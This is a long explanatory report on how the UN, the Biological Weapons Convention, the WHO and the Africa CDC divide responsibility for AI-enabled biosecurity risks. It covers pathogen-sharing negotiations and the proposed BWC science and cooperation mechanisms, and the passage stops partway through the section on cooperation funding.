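# Coordinating the UN, the WHO and regional bodies such as the Africa CDC on AI and biosecurity

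## The threat, the institutions and the rules they work under

Researchers now use artificial intelligence (AI) for much of their work in biology, from searching the literature to designing proteins. This trend, called AI-biology convergence, could speed up the development of vaccines and medicines. It could also help someone cause an outbreak on purpose, and responsibility for preventing that is divided among several international bodies. The United Nations (UN) deals with weapons and has begun to discuss AI, while the World Health Organization (WHO) deals with disease. Regional agencies, such as the African Union's Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), help governments prepare for and respond to outbreaks.

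A harmful project could span several countries without any single body having direct authority over all of it. Suppose that a person gets help from an AI model made by a company in one country, orders DNA from a supplier in a second, and causes an outbreak in a third. The company and the supplier each answer to the laws of their own government. The third country has a duty to report the outbreak to the WHO, which can advise and send help but cannot give orders to the company or inspect the supplier's records. If the outbreak looks deliberate, the matter also goes to UN bodies that deal with weapons, and they too work through governments.

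The same difficulty appears in the bodies' mandates, meaning what their founding texts or members authorise them to do. According to *The International Governance of Bioweapons*, an inventory of twenty global bodies and instruments, many institutions have mandates that touch on the misuse of biology, but almost none has a mandate mainly to prevent biological weapons. The inventory leaves out regional institutions, partly because they have produced little policy of their own on the subject.

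### AI models, biosafety and biosecurity

Governments that want to manage the risk need to consider two kinds of AI model. A general-purpose AI model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, can answer questions and do tasks in many fields, including biology. A biological AI model learns from biological data, such as protein or genome sequences, and predicts or designs biological parts. A student might ask a general-purpose model to explain a paper on influenza, while a drug company might use a biological model to propose a protein that sticks to a tumour cell. Software agents increasingly combine the two, using a general-purpose model to plan the work and run biological models as tools.

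Large companies run many of the leading general-purpose AI models as online services, so they can refuse a request or close an account. Biological models often come from university groups that publish them for anyone to download. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the four years before. The analysts who made the count examined 57 leading tools more closely and found that 82.5% had at least one open-source component. Developers cannot recall a tool once other people have copied it, and a rule for a handful of large AI companies would not cover most of these tools.

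Uplift is how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do a task beyond what they could do with other sources. Researchers disagree about how much uplift today's models give someone with harmful aims, especially in laboratory work.

Some languages have a single word for biosafety and biosecurity. Biosafety means measures that prevent accidental exposure to biological agents or their accidental release, as when a technician catches an infection through a torn glove. Biosecurity means measures that prevent the theft, misuse or deliberate release of biological agents, materials and knowledge, as when an employee steals a vial. A locked freezer and a good inventory help with both. Dual-use research is harder to classify, since scientists do it for good ends but others could use the results to cause harm. A study of how a virus escapes immunity may lead to a better vaccine and also contain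 information useful to a malicious reader.

Neither kind of AI model can make anyone ill by itself. Somebody has to turn a design into physical material, and Chan and colleagues describe DNA synthesis, the manufacture of DNA to order, as a critical control point between the computer and the laboratory. At that point, DNA and RNA makers check both the order and the customer, which is known as synthesis screening. Chan and colleagues warn that AI-assisted design is straining existing screening. They want layered governance, in which everyone in the chain has duties that grow with what a model can do.

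### Binding law, guidance and convening power

Some international bodies can make binding law, some can issue guidance, and some can only bring states together. Much of the argument over who should lead depends on which of these powers each body has.

Binding law creates duties that a state must carry out even when its current government would rather not. A treaty binds only the states that have joined it. A decision of the UN Security Council binds every UN member, including the great majority that had no vote on it. WHO regulations work in an unusual way, because once the member states adopt them in assembly, they bind every member that does not formally reject them within a set time. All these duties fall on governments and reach companies and scientists only through national law, so a treaty that nearly every state has joined can still leave large gaps where national laws are missing.

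Guidance, such as the WHO's laboratory biosafety manual, is advice that states may follow or ignore. It can later gain the force of law within a country, because national regulators with small staffs often copy it into their own rules.

Convening power is the power to call a meeting and set its agenda. The meeting itself creates no duties, but most of the binding rules in this field began in such meetings.

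A body's influence depends on more than whether its rules are binding. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the treaty that bans biological weapons, is binding, but it has no verification system, meaning no agreed way to check whether states are complying. *The Biological Weapons Convention at 50* (2025), a collection of essays from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), puts that gap first among the treaty's limitations. A WHO declaration of an international health emergency comes with recommendations that no state has to obey, yet it has large effects in practice. *From PHEIC to PHECs* (Evaborhene, 2026), a study of emergency powers in Africa, describes how such a declaration triggers the release of emergency funds and the sending of technical teams.

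### The United Nations

The Security Council has fifteen members. Five are permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and each can veto a decision. The General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. In principle the Council comes closest to covering the whole three-country case, because it can oblige every government to control what happens on its territory. It did this in 2004 with Resolution 1540, which requires all states to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state actors such as terrorist groups. A party to the BWC that suspects another of a breach can also ask the Council to investigate, though in practice a permanent member can veto an investigation of itself or an ally.

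Each of the 193 UN members has one vote in the General Assembly. Its resolutions are recommendations, except on internal matters such as the UN budget, and its strength is in bringing countries together. Much of the UN's discussion of AI takes place there, which gives small states a voice they lack in the Security Council or in talks among the countries with large AI companies.

The Secretary-General heads the UN's staff and cannot bind anyone, but can investigate an alleged use of chemical or biological weapons when a member state reports one. The Secretary-General's Mechanism, which dates from 1987, provides this power. It has no standing inspectors and relies on a roster of experts and laboratories that states nominate. The Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) keeps the roster. UNODA (2026) reported that it was updating the roster's records and had held its sixth yearly round of introductory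 sessions for nominees in June. The office also supports the BWC and runs regional centres. As a secretariat, it services meetings and gives advice, while states make the decisions.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The BWC opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975, the first treaty to outlaw an entire category of weapons. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological...* (2025), a background paper for a UN conference, sets out the treaty's main duties. Parties must never develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological weapons (Article I), or help anyone else to do so (Article III). They must take the measures needed to prevent these acts at home (Article IV) and assist any party endangered by a violation (Article VII). Under Article X, the provision many poorer states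 care about most, parties promise the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful uses.

In September 2025 the treaty had 189 parties. Egypt, Somalia and Syria had signed it without ratifying, and Israel and Djibouti had done neither. The parties meet every year and hold a larger review conference about every five years. Since 2023 a Working Group open to all parties has been looking for ways to strengthen the treaty, including measures on compliance and verification and a way to review new science. The group must adopt its report by consensus, so any party can block it. The next review conference, due no later than 2027, will then decide what to do with the group's work.

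The BWC has no organisation of its own, whereas the ban on chemical weapons has one with inspectors. The parties to the BWC created the Implementation Support Unit in 2006 and pay for it themselves. It has four posts inside the Geneva branch of UNODA. The Unit prepares meetings, encourages more states to join and runs a database that matches requests for assistance with offers. It also collects the yearly reports on laboratories, outbreaks and defence research that parties exchange to reassure one another. In the record year, 113 parties submitted a report, about three in five. The Unit cannot inspect a laboratory or rule that a state has broken the treaty.

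### The World Health Organization

The WHO, the UN's specialised agency for health, had 194 member states when the United States and Argentina announced that they were leaving. As of May 2026 it had not confirmed either departure, and its constitution has no clause on withdrawal, according to The Standard's *WHO kicks off annual assembly amid hantavirus, Ebola crises* (2026). Delegations from all members meet each year as the World Health Assembly, which sets policy, appoints the Director-General and approves the budget. The WHO's *Constitution* (1946) allows it to "propose conventions, agreements and regulations, and make recommendations" on international health matters, so it can use binding law as well as guidance.

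The WHO's most important binding text is the International Health Regulations (IHR). *The 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations*, an article on disease surveillance in sub-Saharan Africa, treats them as the core legal framework for detecting, reporting and responding to health threats that may cross borders. A 2005 revision extended the regulations beyond infectious disease to include chemical and radiological hazards. The duty to report applies whether an event is natural, accidental or deliberate, which is useful because the cause may be unknown in the first days of an outbreak. The Director-General can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" after consulting a committee of experts. The committee's advice is not binding, and in 2022 the Director-General declared an emergency for mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox, without its recommendation.

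The Assembly adopted a further binding text, the WHO Pandemic Agreement, in May 2025, but states cannot sign it until they finish an annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing (PABS). Under this system, countries would share pathogens and their genetic sequences quickly and receive a fair share of the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. The WHO gave May 2027 as the new date for the outcome of the negotiations, or earlier if a special session took place in 2026, in a statement included in Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026). The WHO's *Member States advance negotiations on pathogen access and benefit-sharing* (2026) reported that an eighth round of talks ended in September 2026 with progress but no final text.

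The WHO's six regional offices cover Africa, the Americas, the Eastern Mediterranean, Europe, South-East Asia and the Western Pacific. They give technical help and adapt global policy to their regions, but do not make law. The WHO's position is weaker on AI than on disease. One criticism, made in an essay in Think Global Health, is that the organisation supplies technical input but has no decision-making power, while security agencies and technology regulators write the rules.

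### The African Union and the Africa CDC

The African Union's Assembly of heads of state can make decisions that bind its 55 member states, and the Union's founding treaty, the Constitutive Act, allows sanctions on states that do not comply. The Africa CDC does not have this power. Heads of state approved the agency in 2016, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, and it opened in Addis Ababa the next year. Michaud and Isbell (2023), in *Africa CDC*, describe its work as setting norms, coordinating and building capacity, while governments keep primary responsibility for public health within their borders. Ten of its fifteen board members are health ministers, and it works through five regional centres and through national health institutes.

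In July 2022 the African Union approved a revised statute that turned the Africa CDC from a technical arm of the Union into an autonomous agency, as Devex's *How Africa CDC's newly approved autonomy can actually happen* (2022) reported. The agency can now declare a "public health emergency of continental security" after consulting the affected states, and can then coordinate the response. It first declared one on 13 August 2024, over mpox, and lifted it in January 2026. Evaborhene writes that the new power is limited because a WHO declaration automatically draws attention and money from around the world, whereas the Africa CDC has to campaign for recognition of its own declarations.

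The Africa CDC and the WHO's African office cover different countries. Michaud and Isbell list several African Union members that lie outside the WHO's African region, among them Somalia, Libya, Morocco and Tunisia. The Africa CDC serves Somalia, for example, but within the WHO the country comes under the Eastern Mediterranean office. As a UN member, Somalia must comply with Resolution 1540, but in September 2025 it was still not a party to the BWC. A suspicious outbreak there would bring in two health agencies with different regional partners, and the main treaty on biological weapons would not fully apply. The Africa CDC's 2016 statute called for a clear framework with the WHO to avoid overlap. The WHO's African office works mainly through health ministers, while the Africa CDC can go straight to heads of state.

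| Body | Founding text | Members | Powers over states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council | UN Charter, 1945 | 15 states, five with a veto | Can bind all UN members |
| General Assembly | UN Charter, 1945 | 193 states | Recommends and convenes |
| Secretary-General, with UNODA | UN Charter, 1945 | None (UN staff) | Can investigate alleged use of weapons; cannot bind |
| BWC | Treaty, in force since 1975 | 189 parties | Binds its parties; no verification |
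| Implementation Support Unit | Review conference decision, 2006 | None (serves BWC parties) | Supports meetings and exchanges of information |
| WHO | Constitution, 1946 | 194 states, two departures unconfirmed | Can adopt binding regulations, which members may reject; negotiates treaties; issues guidance; declares global emergencies |
| WHO regional offices | WHO Constitution, 1946 | States of each region | Guidance and technical help |
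| African Union | Constitutive Act, 2000 | 55 states | Can bind its members |
| Africa CDC | Statute of 2016, revised 2022 | None (serves the 55) | Declares continental emergencies, coordinates and advises; cannot bind |

### Five views on who should lead

None of these bodies has a founding text that mentions AI, and people who know the field well draw different conclusions from that.

- Some would work through existing health rules with the WHO in the lead, because every outbreak needs the same detection and response whatever its cause.
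- Others would strengthen the BWC, since it already bans the act that everyone fears; Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, wants any new measures under it to cover AI-enabled risks.
- A third camp wants new international rules on AI, on the ground that health and weapons law was written for pathogens and governments, and the new risk begins with models and their developers.
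- Supporters of regional leadership would give the Africa CDC and similar agencies the main role, because they know local conditions and can move before a global body has made up its mind.
- The remaining view is that states and companies should act first, since they control the models and the DNA orders today and a treaty may take a decade.

People disagree partly about the size of the threat. If AI adds little to what a determined person could already do, better disease surveillance may be most of what is needed, but if it adds a lot, the case for controls on the models becomes much stronger. People also disagree about how far existing law reaches, particularly whether duties that states accepted decades ago already require them to regulate AI developers. Who should lead joint action in a crisis is a separate question, because a body with an excellent mandate may still be the wrong one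 to take charge in the first week of a suspected attack. A final question is whether the institutions have the money, members and political agreement to do what their supporters ask of them.

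## The case for working through existing health rules, led by the WHO

People who want the WHO to lead point out that governments already have rules and guidance for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, but many have yet to put them into practice. A new treaty on AI would not train any biosafety officers. Because an AI model cannot make anyone ill by itself, they argue, governments gain most from better oversight of laboratories, whatever software the scientists use.

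The WHO also works with health ministries through its regional and country offices, and those ministries often run public laboratories. The BWC's small support unit has no comparable network. Outbreaks usually reach the health ministry first, and the duty to report them under the International Health Regulations applies whatever the cause.

The Global Health Security Agenda, a partnership of nearly 70 countries with international organisations, charities and companies, has applied this reasoning to AI. Its working group on biosafety and biosecurity set out its position in the *APP3 Statement on the Importance of Biosafety and Biosecurity*, soon after the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. The group wants strong biosafety and biosecurity systems against every threat, "whether natural, accidental, or deliberate", and its first recommendation is to support the WHO's guidance on dual-use research.

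There is some evidence that countries neglect the tools they have. According to Health Policy Watch's *Biosecurity Guide Warns of Risks from AI, Cyber-attacks and Amateur Experiments*, a WHO review in 2022 found that awareness of biosafety and biosecurity was among member states' "weakest core capacities". That fits the supporters' diagnosis but leaves open whether more guidance from the WHO would solve the problem, since the same governments did little with older guidance.

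### The 2022 framework for dual-use research

The central text for this approach is the WHO's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) (the Framework). It covers laboratory biosafety, laboratory biosecurity and the oversight of dual-use research, which the WHO groups as biorisk management. Soumya Swaminathan, then the WHO's chief scientist, called it a starting point that each country would have to adapt to its own needs.

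The Framework has nine values and principles, each with commitments, and tools for acting on them. The WHO describes the values as an ethical compass in its *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) and explains what they mean for heads of laboratories. They should assess the risks of each project, including how easily the organism spreads and how others might misuse the work. They should also keep staff trained, take responsibility for safety and security, and talk openly with researchers and biosafety specialists.

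The tools are more concrete and include a six-step approach to setting up biorisk management, advice on creating review boards for dual-use research, and separate checklists for governments, scientists, research institutions, funders, publishers, civil society and private companies. The WHO also wrote seven fictional training scenarios, on subjects such as DNA synthesis and gene therapy, and three case studies of real research, including one on the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus.

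Suppose a university team wants to use a biological AI model to predict how a virus might change over the next few years. Under the Framework, the scientists would consider at the planning stage whether someone could misuse their results. The funder would go through its own checklist before paying for the work, and the university's review board could ask for changes or extra precautions. If the team found something unexpected halfway through, it would reassess the risk. A journal would then consider whether to publish everything, including data and code. The government would be responsible for passing the laws, paying for training and making sure the others know their duties.

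This division of labour means that several people look at a risky project before its results spread. But it works only if each of them recognises the risk, and the WHO says that many researchers do not realise their work has dual-use potential. It also notes that no international standard exists for weighing the risks and benefits of dual-use research, and that practice among journals is inconsistent.

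The Framework fits AI only in part. It covers the university team in the example well, because the team's institution has funders, a review board and an interest in publishing. A software company that trains a general-purpose AI model has none of these and may not see itself as part of the life sciences. The WHO's advice on the private sector is for "companies operating in the life sciences domain", and none of the seven scenarios has AI in its title. The Framework goes further on data. In it, the WHO warns that people could misuse large biological datasets and asks that they be managed securely, which matters for AI because biological models learn from such data.

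### The advisory group and the Uganda pilot

A new panel that helps the WHO keep this guidance up to date first met in January 2024. The WHO's *Technical Advisory Group on the Responsible Use of the Life Sciences* sets out the panel's terms. The WHO appointed twenty members for two years in a personal capacity, and they may not take instructions from any government. They advise on new science, point out gaps in the governance of dual-use research, suggest priorities and comment on the WHO's own project in this area. If the WHO asks, they can also advise on a reporting mechanism, which would go beyond guidance.

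The WHO looked for expertise in AI, among other fields, for the panel. The listed members come mostly from public health agencies, universities and government science bodies, and none is listed as an employee of an AI company. That protects the panel's independence, but it also leaves the panel with no obvious inside knowledge of how developers test a model or decide what it may answer. The panel has no power over governments or companies.

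One member, Maxwell Otim Onapa, is a commissioner in the government of Uganda, where the WHO has piloted the Framework. *Piloting of the global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences*, from the WHO Regional Office for Africa, places the pilot in the context of AI-biology convergence. It describes large potential gains in preventing, diagnosing and treating disease, along with the danger that people will misuse well-meant research or cause harm by accident. Such a pilot can test whether a ministry and its research institutions find the checklists usable. It can hardly show whether the checklists prevent misuse, because deliberate misuse is too rare for one country's experience to provide much evidence.

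The WHO had also announced a tool for evaluating how well countries apply the Framework, but in February 2026 it still listed the tool as forthcoming. More than three years after the Framework's publication, supporters therefore had little systematic evidence that it changes what laboratories do.

### Laboratory security, and where AI comes into it

In June 2024 the WHO published updated guidance on laboratory biosecurity for national regulators and institutions that handle high-consequence pathogens. Health Policy Watch reported that it covers staff screening and training, audits, cybersecurity and a step-by-step method for assessing risk. The WHO also proposed national and international bodies to approve and oversee research with hazardous agents.

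This guidance lists AI among several developments that could threaten a laboratory's security, along with genetic engineering, disinformation and experiments by amateurs. Digital security was already a problem that month, when hackers disabled South Africa's National Health Laboratory Service, leaving public hospitals without test results, and another attack disrupted blood tests in Britain. A laboratory that cannot protect its patient records may not be able to protect its inventory of samples either, although neither attack was an attempt to steal a pathogen.

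The World Health Assembly gave the subject political backing in 2024 with its resolution "Strengthening laboratory biological risk management". The resolution calls on member states to build biological risk management into their national laboratory strategies and asks the WHO to guide them on agents whose release would have "potentially catastrophic consequences". Both requests concern laboratories and the agents inside them, and neither gives the WHO a task in overseeing AI models.

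The WHO has guidance for AI developers on the ethics and governance of large multi-modal models, which can take in several kinds of data, such as text and images. The Global Health Security Agenda describes more than forty recommendations in it for governments, technology companies and the medical community on using such models to promote and protect health. This guidance cannot stand in for biosecurity rules, because a model could meet every standard for safe and fair use in a clinic and still give dangerous help to someone who wants to cause an outbreak. It does show that the WHO can write for technology companies when its members want it to.

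### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

Guidance is voluntary, so supporters of a WHO-led approach have a strong interest in the Pandemic Agreement, which will bind the states that join it. States cannot sign it until the PABS annex is finished, an arrangement that the *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2026) calls uncommon in international law. Sixty states must then ratify the Agreement before it enters into force, according to The Standard's *Kenya, African leaders reject free use of pathogen data by developed states*.

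The annex is hard to finish because each side has something the other wants. Countries where outbreaks begin have the samples and sequences. Richer countries have most of the companies that turn them into vaccines, and during the COVID-19 pandemic those countries bought up scarce doses first. Article 12 of the Agreement therefore puts access to pathogens and the sharing of benefits on an equal footing, and the annex has to set out how this will work in practice.

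*Pandemic Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) describes two rival designs that reached the negotiators in July 2026. The African proposal is a "federated" system, in which samples and data stay with the country or region that holds them. A user registers once in a central catalogue, which passes each request to the right holder. The analysis runs where the data are, and only the results leave. A manufacturer must also sign a contract with the WHO to donate 10% of the resulting products and supply another 10% at cost.

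The European Union and other developed countries favour a "hybrid" system, which allows for the many platforms on which scientists already share sequences. Its binding duties vary with the type of user and whether there is an emergency. Countries could also share pathogens outside the formal system on terms they negotiate themselves (Cullinan, 2026, *Pandemic Talks Consider Two Opposing Models for Pathogen Sharing*).

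| | Federated model | Hybrid model |
|---|---|---|
| Main backers | WHO Africa region with Egypt, Somalia and Sudan | European Union and other developed countries |
| Where sequence data sit | With the country or regional holder | On several platforms, some of them open |
| Identity of users | Every user registers | Critics say it would allow anonymous access |
| Benefits | Contract with the WHO for each manufacturer | A mix of binding and voluntary commitments |
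| Main objection | Could slow access to data | Could let companies avoid sharing benefits |

At the eighth meeting, in September, delegates discussed which pathogens the system should cover. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO*, a report for the campaign group Third World Network, describes early agreement on combining a list of known pathogens with criteria for new ones. The criteria matter for biosecurity because a list alone would miss a previously unseen engineered pathogen. Delegates also broadly agreed on the sequence of steps after a pathogen is detected. A country would assess the risk, notify the WHO, make samples and sequences available through authorised bodies, and attach permanent identifiers to both.

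Countries did not agree that any of this should be a legal duty. Many developed countries want notification within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen. Others want to assess the risk before they report, because scientists sometimes find a new virus in a remote animal population where it threatens nobody. Several developing countries will not promise early sharing unless they also receive benefits early, in outbreaks and international emergencies as well as pandemics.

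Negotiating positions had barely changed when the ninth meeting opened on 2 November 2026. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* that Algeria, speaking for the African group, called access and benefit-sharing inseparable, and that Pakistan and India took the same position for their regions. The WHO's Director-General reminded delegates that the UN General Assembly had just called for the talks to conclude, and urged them to accept a workable system that they could improve later.

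The meeting ended on 13 November without a finished annex. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reported that negotiators made progress on benefit-sharing and the role of laboratories. They planned three more sessions for January, February and March. The WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) still gives May 2027 as the target.

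Some governments are making their own arrangements in the meantime. Health Policy Watch's *Africa is Stuck Between Global Pathogen-Sharing Talks and Conflicting US Bilateral Agreements* describes talks in which the United States offers to resume health aid in return for access to pathogens. If companies can get samples through such deals, they have less reason to accept the WHO's terms.

### Should pathogen sequences be open to everyone?

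Most of the argument over PABS is about fairness, but in February 2026 a group of scientists and campaigners objected on security grounds. Their open letter, published as IT for Change's *Biosecurity Issues in the PABS Negotiations* (2026), argues that AI and synthetic biology are advancing faster than the safeguards on which the draft annex relies. The draft pointed to existing national and international biosafety and biosecurity laws. The signatories considered this too weak for a global system that would spread the genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, because national safeguards vary so much.

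The letter calls for the annex to require that everyone who receives a sample or a sequence be identified and bound by contract to minimum security standards. Databases would keep records of who used what. Users would report accidents and computer security breaches, and would tell the WHO about research that makes a pathogen more dangerous. The letter also rejects the idea that open science requires anonymous access, citing UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on open science, which asks governments to guard against harmful uses.

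Third World Network's *WHO* (2026) attributes the letter to "more than two dozen scientific organizations and leading researchers", but the published list has five scientific organisations, four individual academics and fifteen civil society groups, including Third World Network itself. Some of these groups also want registration because it would help to enforce benefit-sharing. This makes the letter poor evidence of what biosecurity specialists in general think, but it does not make the security argument wrong.

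The main argument for openness is speed. In the first days of an outbreak, laboratories around the world need the pathogen's genetic sequence to design tests and start work on vaccines, and nobody knows in advance which laboratory will make the crucial discovery. Researchers connected with the European Virus Archive have asked negotiators to preserve open access to sequence data. They also want the system to have a broad scope, because scientists often recognise a pathogen's pandemic potential only after it has spread. Some states already share sequences openly. Under the UK Health Security Agency's policy, *Pathogen genomic data sharing*, all pathogen genomes go to a fully open database, while staff assess the accompanying details and can remove any that raise a risk.

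Developed countries have argued similarly in the talks that even simple registration would hinder researchers in rich and poor countries alike. But in a letter to the European Union, Third World Network and other groups pointed out that EU member states regularly submit sequences to GISAID, a database that requires users to register and accept terms. Registration evidently does not stop useful research. But GISAID also shows the danger of letting a gatekeeper control access. Think Global Health's *To Finish the Pandemic Agreement, WHO Needs a Trustworthy Viral Database* criticises it for cutting off leading research initiatives without justification, and argues that a global system cannot depend on a private body that answers to nobody.

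Registration would probably improve safety less than the letter implies, at least for known pathogens. Anyone can copy sequences from unrestricted databases such as GenBank, and a new annex could not retrieve them. A registered user can also have bad intentions. Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, makes a related point about benefits: companies can often get pathogens or sequences elsewhere, so a condition on access gives governments little leverage. He proposes that governments instead enforce benefit-sharing when a manufacturer seeks approval to sell a product. If alternative sources weaken the system's control over vaccine companies, they would also weaken its control over malicious users.

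Registration would be more useful for newly discovered pathogens, and for investigators tracing afterwards who had access to what. The federated model would go further, because users could analyse data without downloading them, and a developer could not simply copy a new collection into a training set. The delay this would cause is uncertain. The African proposal cites a European genomic network that answers queries in about 5 to 30 minutes, but query times don't show how long a new user would wait for approval or a company would take to negotiate a contract.

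Negotiators could also treat security and fairness separately. A database could check users' identities and keep records for security without requiring every scientist to join a benefit-sharing scheme. The African group would probably not accept that alone, since its main demand is that access be linked to benefits.

The WHO has encouraged both openness and caution. The Framework calls for secure management of biological data, while the WHO's principles on sharing pathogen genomes, also from 2022, encourage scientists to put sequences in public repositories promptly. The WHO updated those principles in October 2025, according to CIDRAP's *Coronavirus Vaccines R&D Roadmap*. Both aims are reasonable, but a country following the WHO's advice still has to decide for itself which sequences, if any, are too sensitive to publish.

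### Voluntary guidance and the rules on AI

The most obvious weakness of this approach is that governments can ignore the Framework and the laboratory guidance without consequence. Compliance is likely to be best in countries that already have careful regulators and worst in those where a negligent laboratory would face little scrutiny. The Pandemic Agreement would add binding duties on pathogens, but it may not take effect for years, and its annex covers the sharing of pathogens and benefits, not the safety of AI models.

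Critics also say that health bodies are missing from forums where governments work out rules on AI, such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries that is drafting AI norms. The Think Global Health essay that makes this criticism calls for health officials to take part in such forums, so it partly supports the case for a stronger WHO.

Even allies of the WHO want more than it now provides. The Global Health Security Agenda backs the Framework but also calls for an international "AI-Bio Forum" to develop safeguards for AI models, and for national rules that can change more quickly. It seems to accept that laboratory oversight will not be enough by itself.

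Supporters reply that voluntary guidance can take effect faster. A health ministry could use the Framework as soon as the WHO published it in 2022, whereas states have still not been able to sign the Pandemic Agreement they adopted in 2025. Guidance can also become law one country at a time. In its questions and answers on the Framework, the WHO invites governments to use it in drafting legislation, regulations and national guidelines. A parliament could, for instance, require every university that works with dangerous pathogens to have a review board, and make public research money conditional on the board's approval. The duty would then be binding in that country, which would not have to wait for 193 other governments.

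Scientific publishing shows roughly what to expect from the voluntary stage. Many journals began checking papers for dual-use risks without a treaty requiring it, which supports the claim about speed. But the checks differ between journals, and authors can publish elsewhere. When the WHO met publishers and editors in September 2025, participants discussed AI as a new difficulty and the weak points that alternative publication routes create. The WHO's meeting report, *Governance of dual-use research*, calls for more consistent assessment and better handling of sensitive data and code.

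National laws based on the Framework could remove much of that unevenness within a country's borders. They would apply to its universities, funders and laboratories, and could apply to its AI companies if legislators chose to include them. But they would not give a health ministry in Kampala authority over a model that a company trains and runs in California.

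## The case for strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention

The BWC would not give that ministry authority over a Californian company either, but its supporters want to build on a promise almost every government has already made, never to develop biological weapons by any means. *Biological weapons and health security threats*, a yearbook chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), counts 190 parties to the treaty now that Comoros and Kiribati have joined. A state that used an AI model to design a biological weapon would break Article I, just as it would if it used the methods of the 1960s. It is less clear whether the treaty also legally obliges governments to regulate the models, but supporters think the basic rule is sound. They want to add the mechanisms the treaty has always lacked for following new science, checking compliance and helping states that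 struggle to carry out their duties.

Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador who chairs the current talks, linked them to AI when he opened the August 2026 session. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by the observer Richard Guthrie, records his speech. Meyer mentioned recent reports that scientists were using AI to design viruses that do not occur in nature. He saw important medical opportunities in this work but warned that the technology may be advancing faster than governments can learn to govern it. He told the delegates that "closing that gap is precisely why our work here matters".

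### How the treaty came to have no verification

The governments that negotiated the BWC during the Cold War left out inspections. The Soviet Union took advantage of this, joining the treaty while secretly running a large weapons programme, which President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. By then the parties had asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to examine possible checks, and the group identified 21 measures. A special conference in 1994 set up the Ad Hoc Group, which spent years negotiating a legally binding protocol.

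In 2001 the United States said it could not accept the protocol, arguing that the checks would miss cheats while exposing American biodefence work and trade secrets. The Ad Hoc Group worked by consensus, so the American refusal ended the talks, even though some delegates wanted to carry on (CBW Events, *Closure of WG7, some reflections*, 2025). A protocol without the United States would have left out many of the world's leading biotechnology companies, and it is hard to know how much it would have achieved.

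Verification returned to the agenda only at the 2022 Review Conference, which created the current Working Group. The conference gave the group seven topics, including science, verification, national laws and finance, and fifteen days of meetings a year from 2023 to 2026. It also decided in principle to develop two new mechanisms, one for scientific advice and one for international cooperation, and left the group to work out the details. Governments hoped for a result by the end of 2025, but the group missed that date.

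In the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), Meyer set out recommendations the group might make. Delegates have revised this October 2025 text many times since. Its recommendations on science refer to "emerging and converging technologies" and do not single out AI. This wording will not go out of date quickly, but it leaves later meetings to decide how much attention AI should get.

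### A mechanism for scientific advice

Under Article XII, the parties must take new science into account when they review the treaty, but AI models can change a great deal in the five years between reviews. The October 2025 draft would therefore create a standing advisory mechanism.

| Body | Members | Regular meetings | What it would produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review Group | One expert from each party that nominates one | Four days a year | A broad yearly review |
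| Reporting Committee | 25 independent experts | Two meetings of three days each a year | Findings and recommendations |
| Temporary working groups | Up to 15 experts, including outsiders | As needed | A report on one issue |

Suppose governments become worried in 2028 about a new kind of biological AI model. Their annual meeting that December could assign the topic to the mechanism, but only if it fits a theme the Review Conference has already chosen. The Review Group would meet within about 90 days and write a general assessment. The Reporting Committee would meet twice during 2029, add its findings and recommendations, and send them to the parties in time for that December's meeting. Governments would get the advice about a year after asking for it, and developers might have released several newer models by then.

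A temporary working group could study the subject in more depth, but it would need money, and any state could block it by objecting during a written approval procedure. Its chair could invite specialists from industry, which matters for AI because the draft's list of sources of Reporting Committee members includes universities, biological companies and military organisations but not AI developers.

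The mechanism resembles one for chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out inspections under the chemical weapons ban, has had a Scientific Advisory Board since 1998. The board also has 25 independent experts and can use temporary working groups. But the organisation's Director-General appoints the members, puts questions to them and passes on their advice, and a permanent technical staff can follow it up. The BWC has no Director-General, so its parties would choose the experts and topics themselves, which would give them more control over the advice but also more opportunities to block it.

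Since 2022 Russia has objected to how observers take part in the annual meetings of the parties, and CBW Events reports that this has reduced the meetings to brief procedural sessions. If a science mechanism depended on the same meetings for its topics and budget, disputes unrelated to science could stall it. The role of the annual meeting is one of the questions Meyer set aside in August because delegates disagreed too much.

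In August, delegates agreed that the Review Group would report to the parties every year and that each Review Conference would receive a compilation covering five years. They could not agree on how to word the requirement for geographical and gender balance among the experts. According to a machine-generated transcript from the United Nations, Uganda's delegate said he would be shocked if experts discussed outbreaks that affect his country without representatives from places like it. Panama, Cuba and Togo also wanted stronger wording. For countries with few AI specialists, a seat on the committee may be the easiest way to influence what the parties hear about AI.

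### Money and training for poorer states

The cooperation mechanism would put into practice Article X's promise to share biology for peaceful uses. In the draft, a Steering Group of 20 states would select projects for a yearly programme, which all the parties would then approve or reject as a whole. The Implementation Support Unit would administer the fund that pays for the programme.

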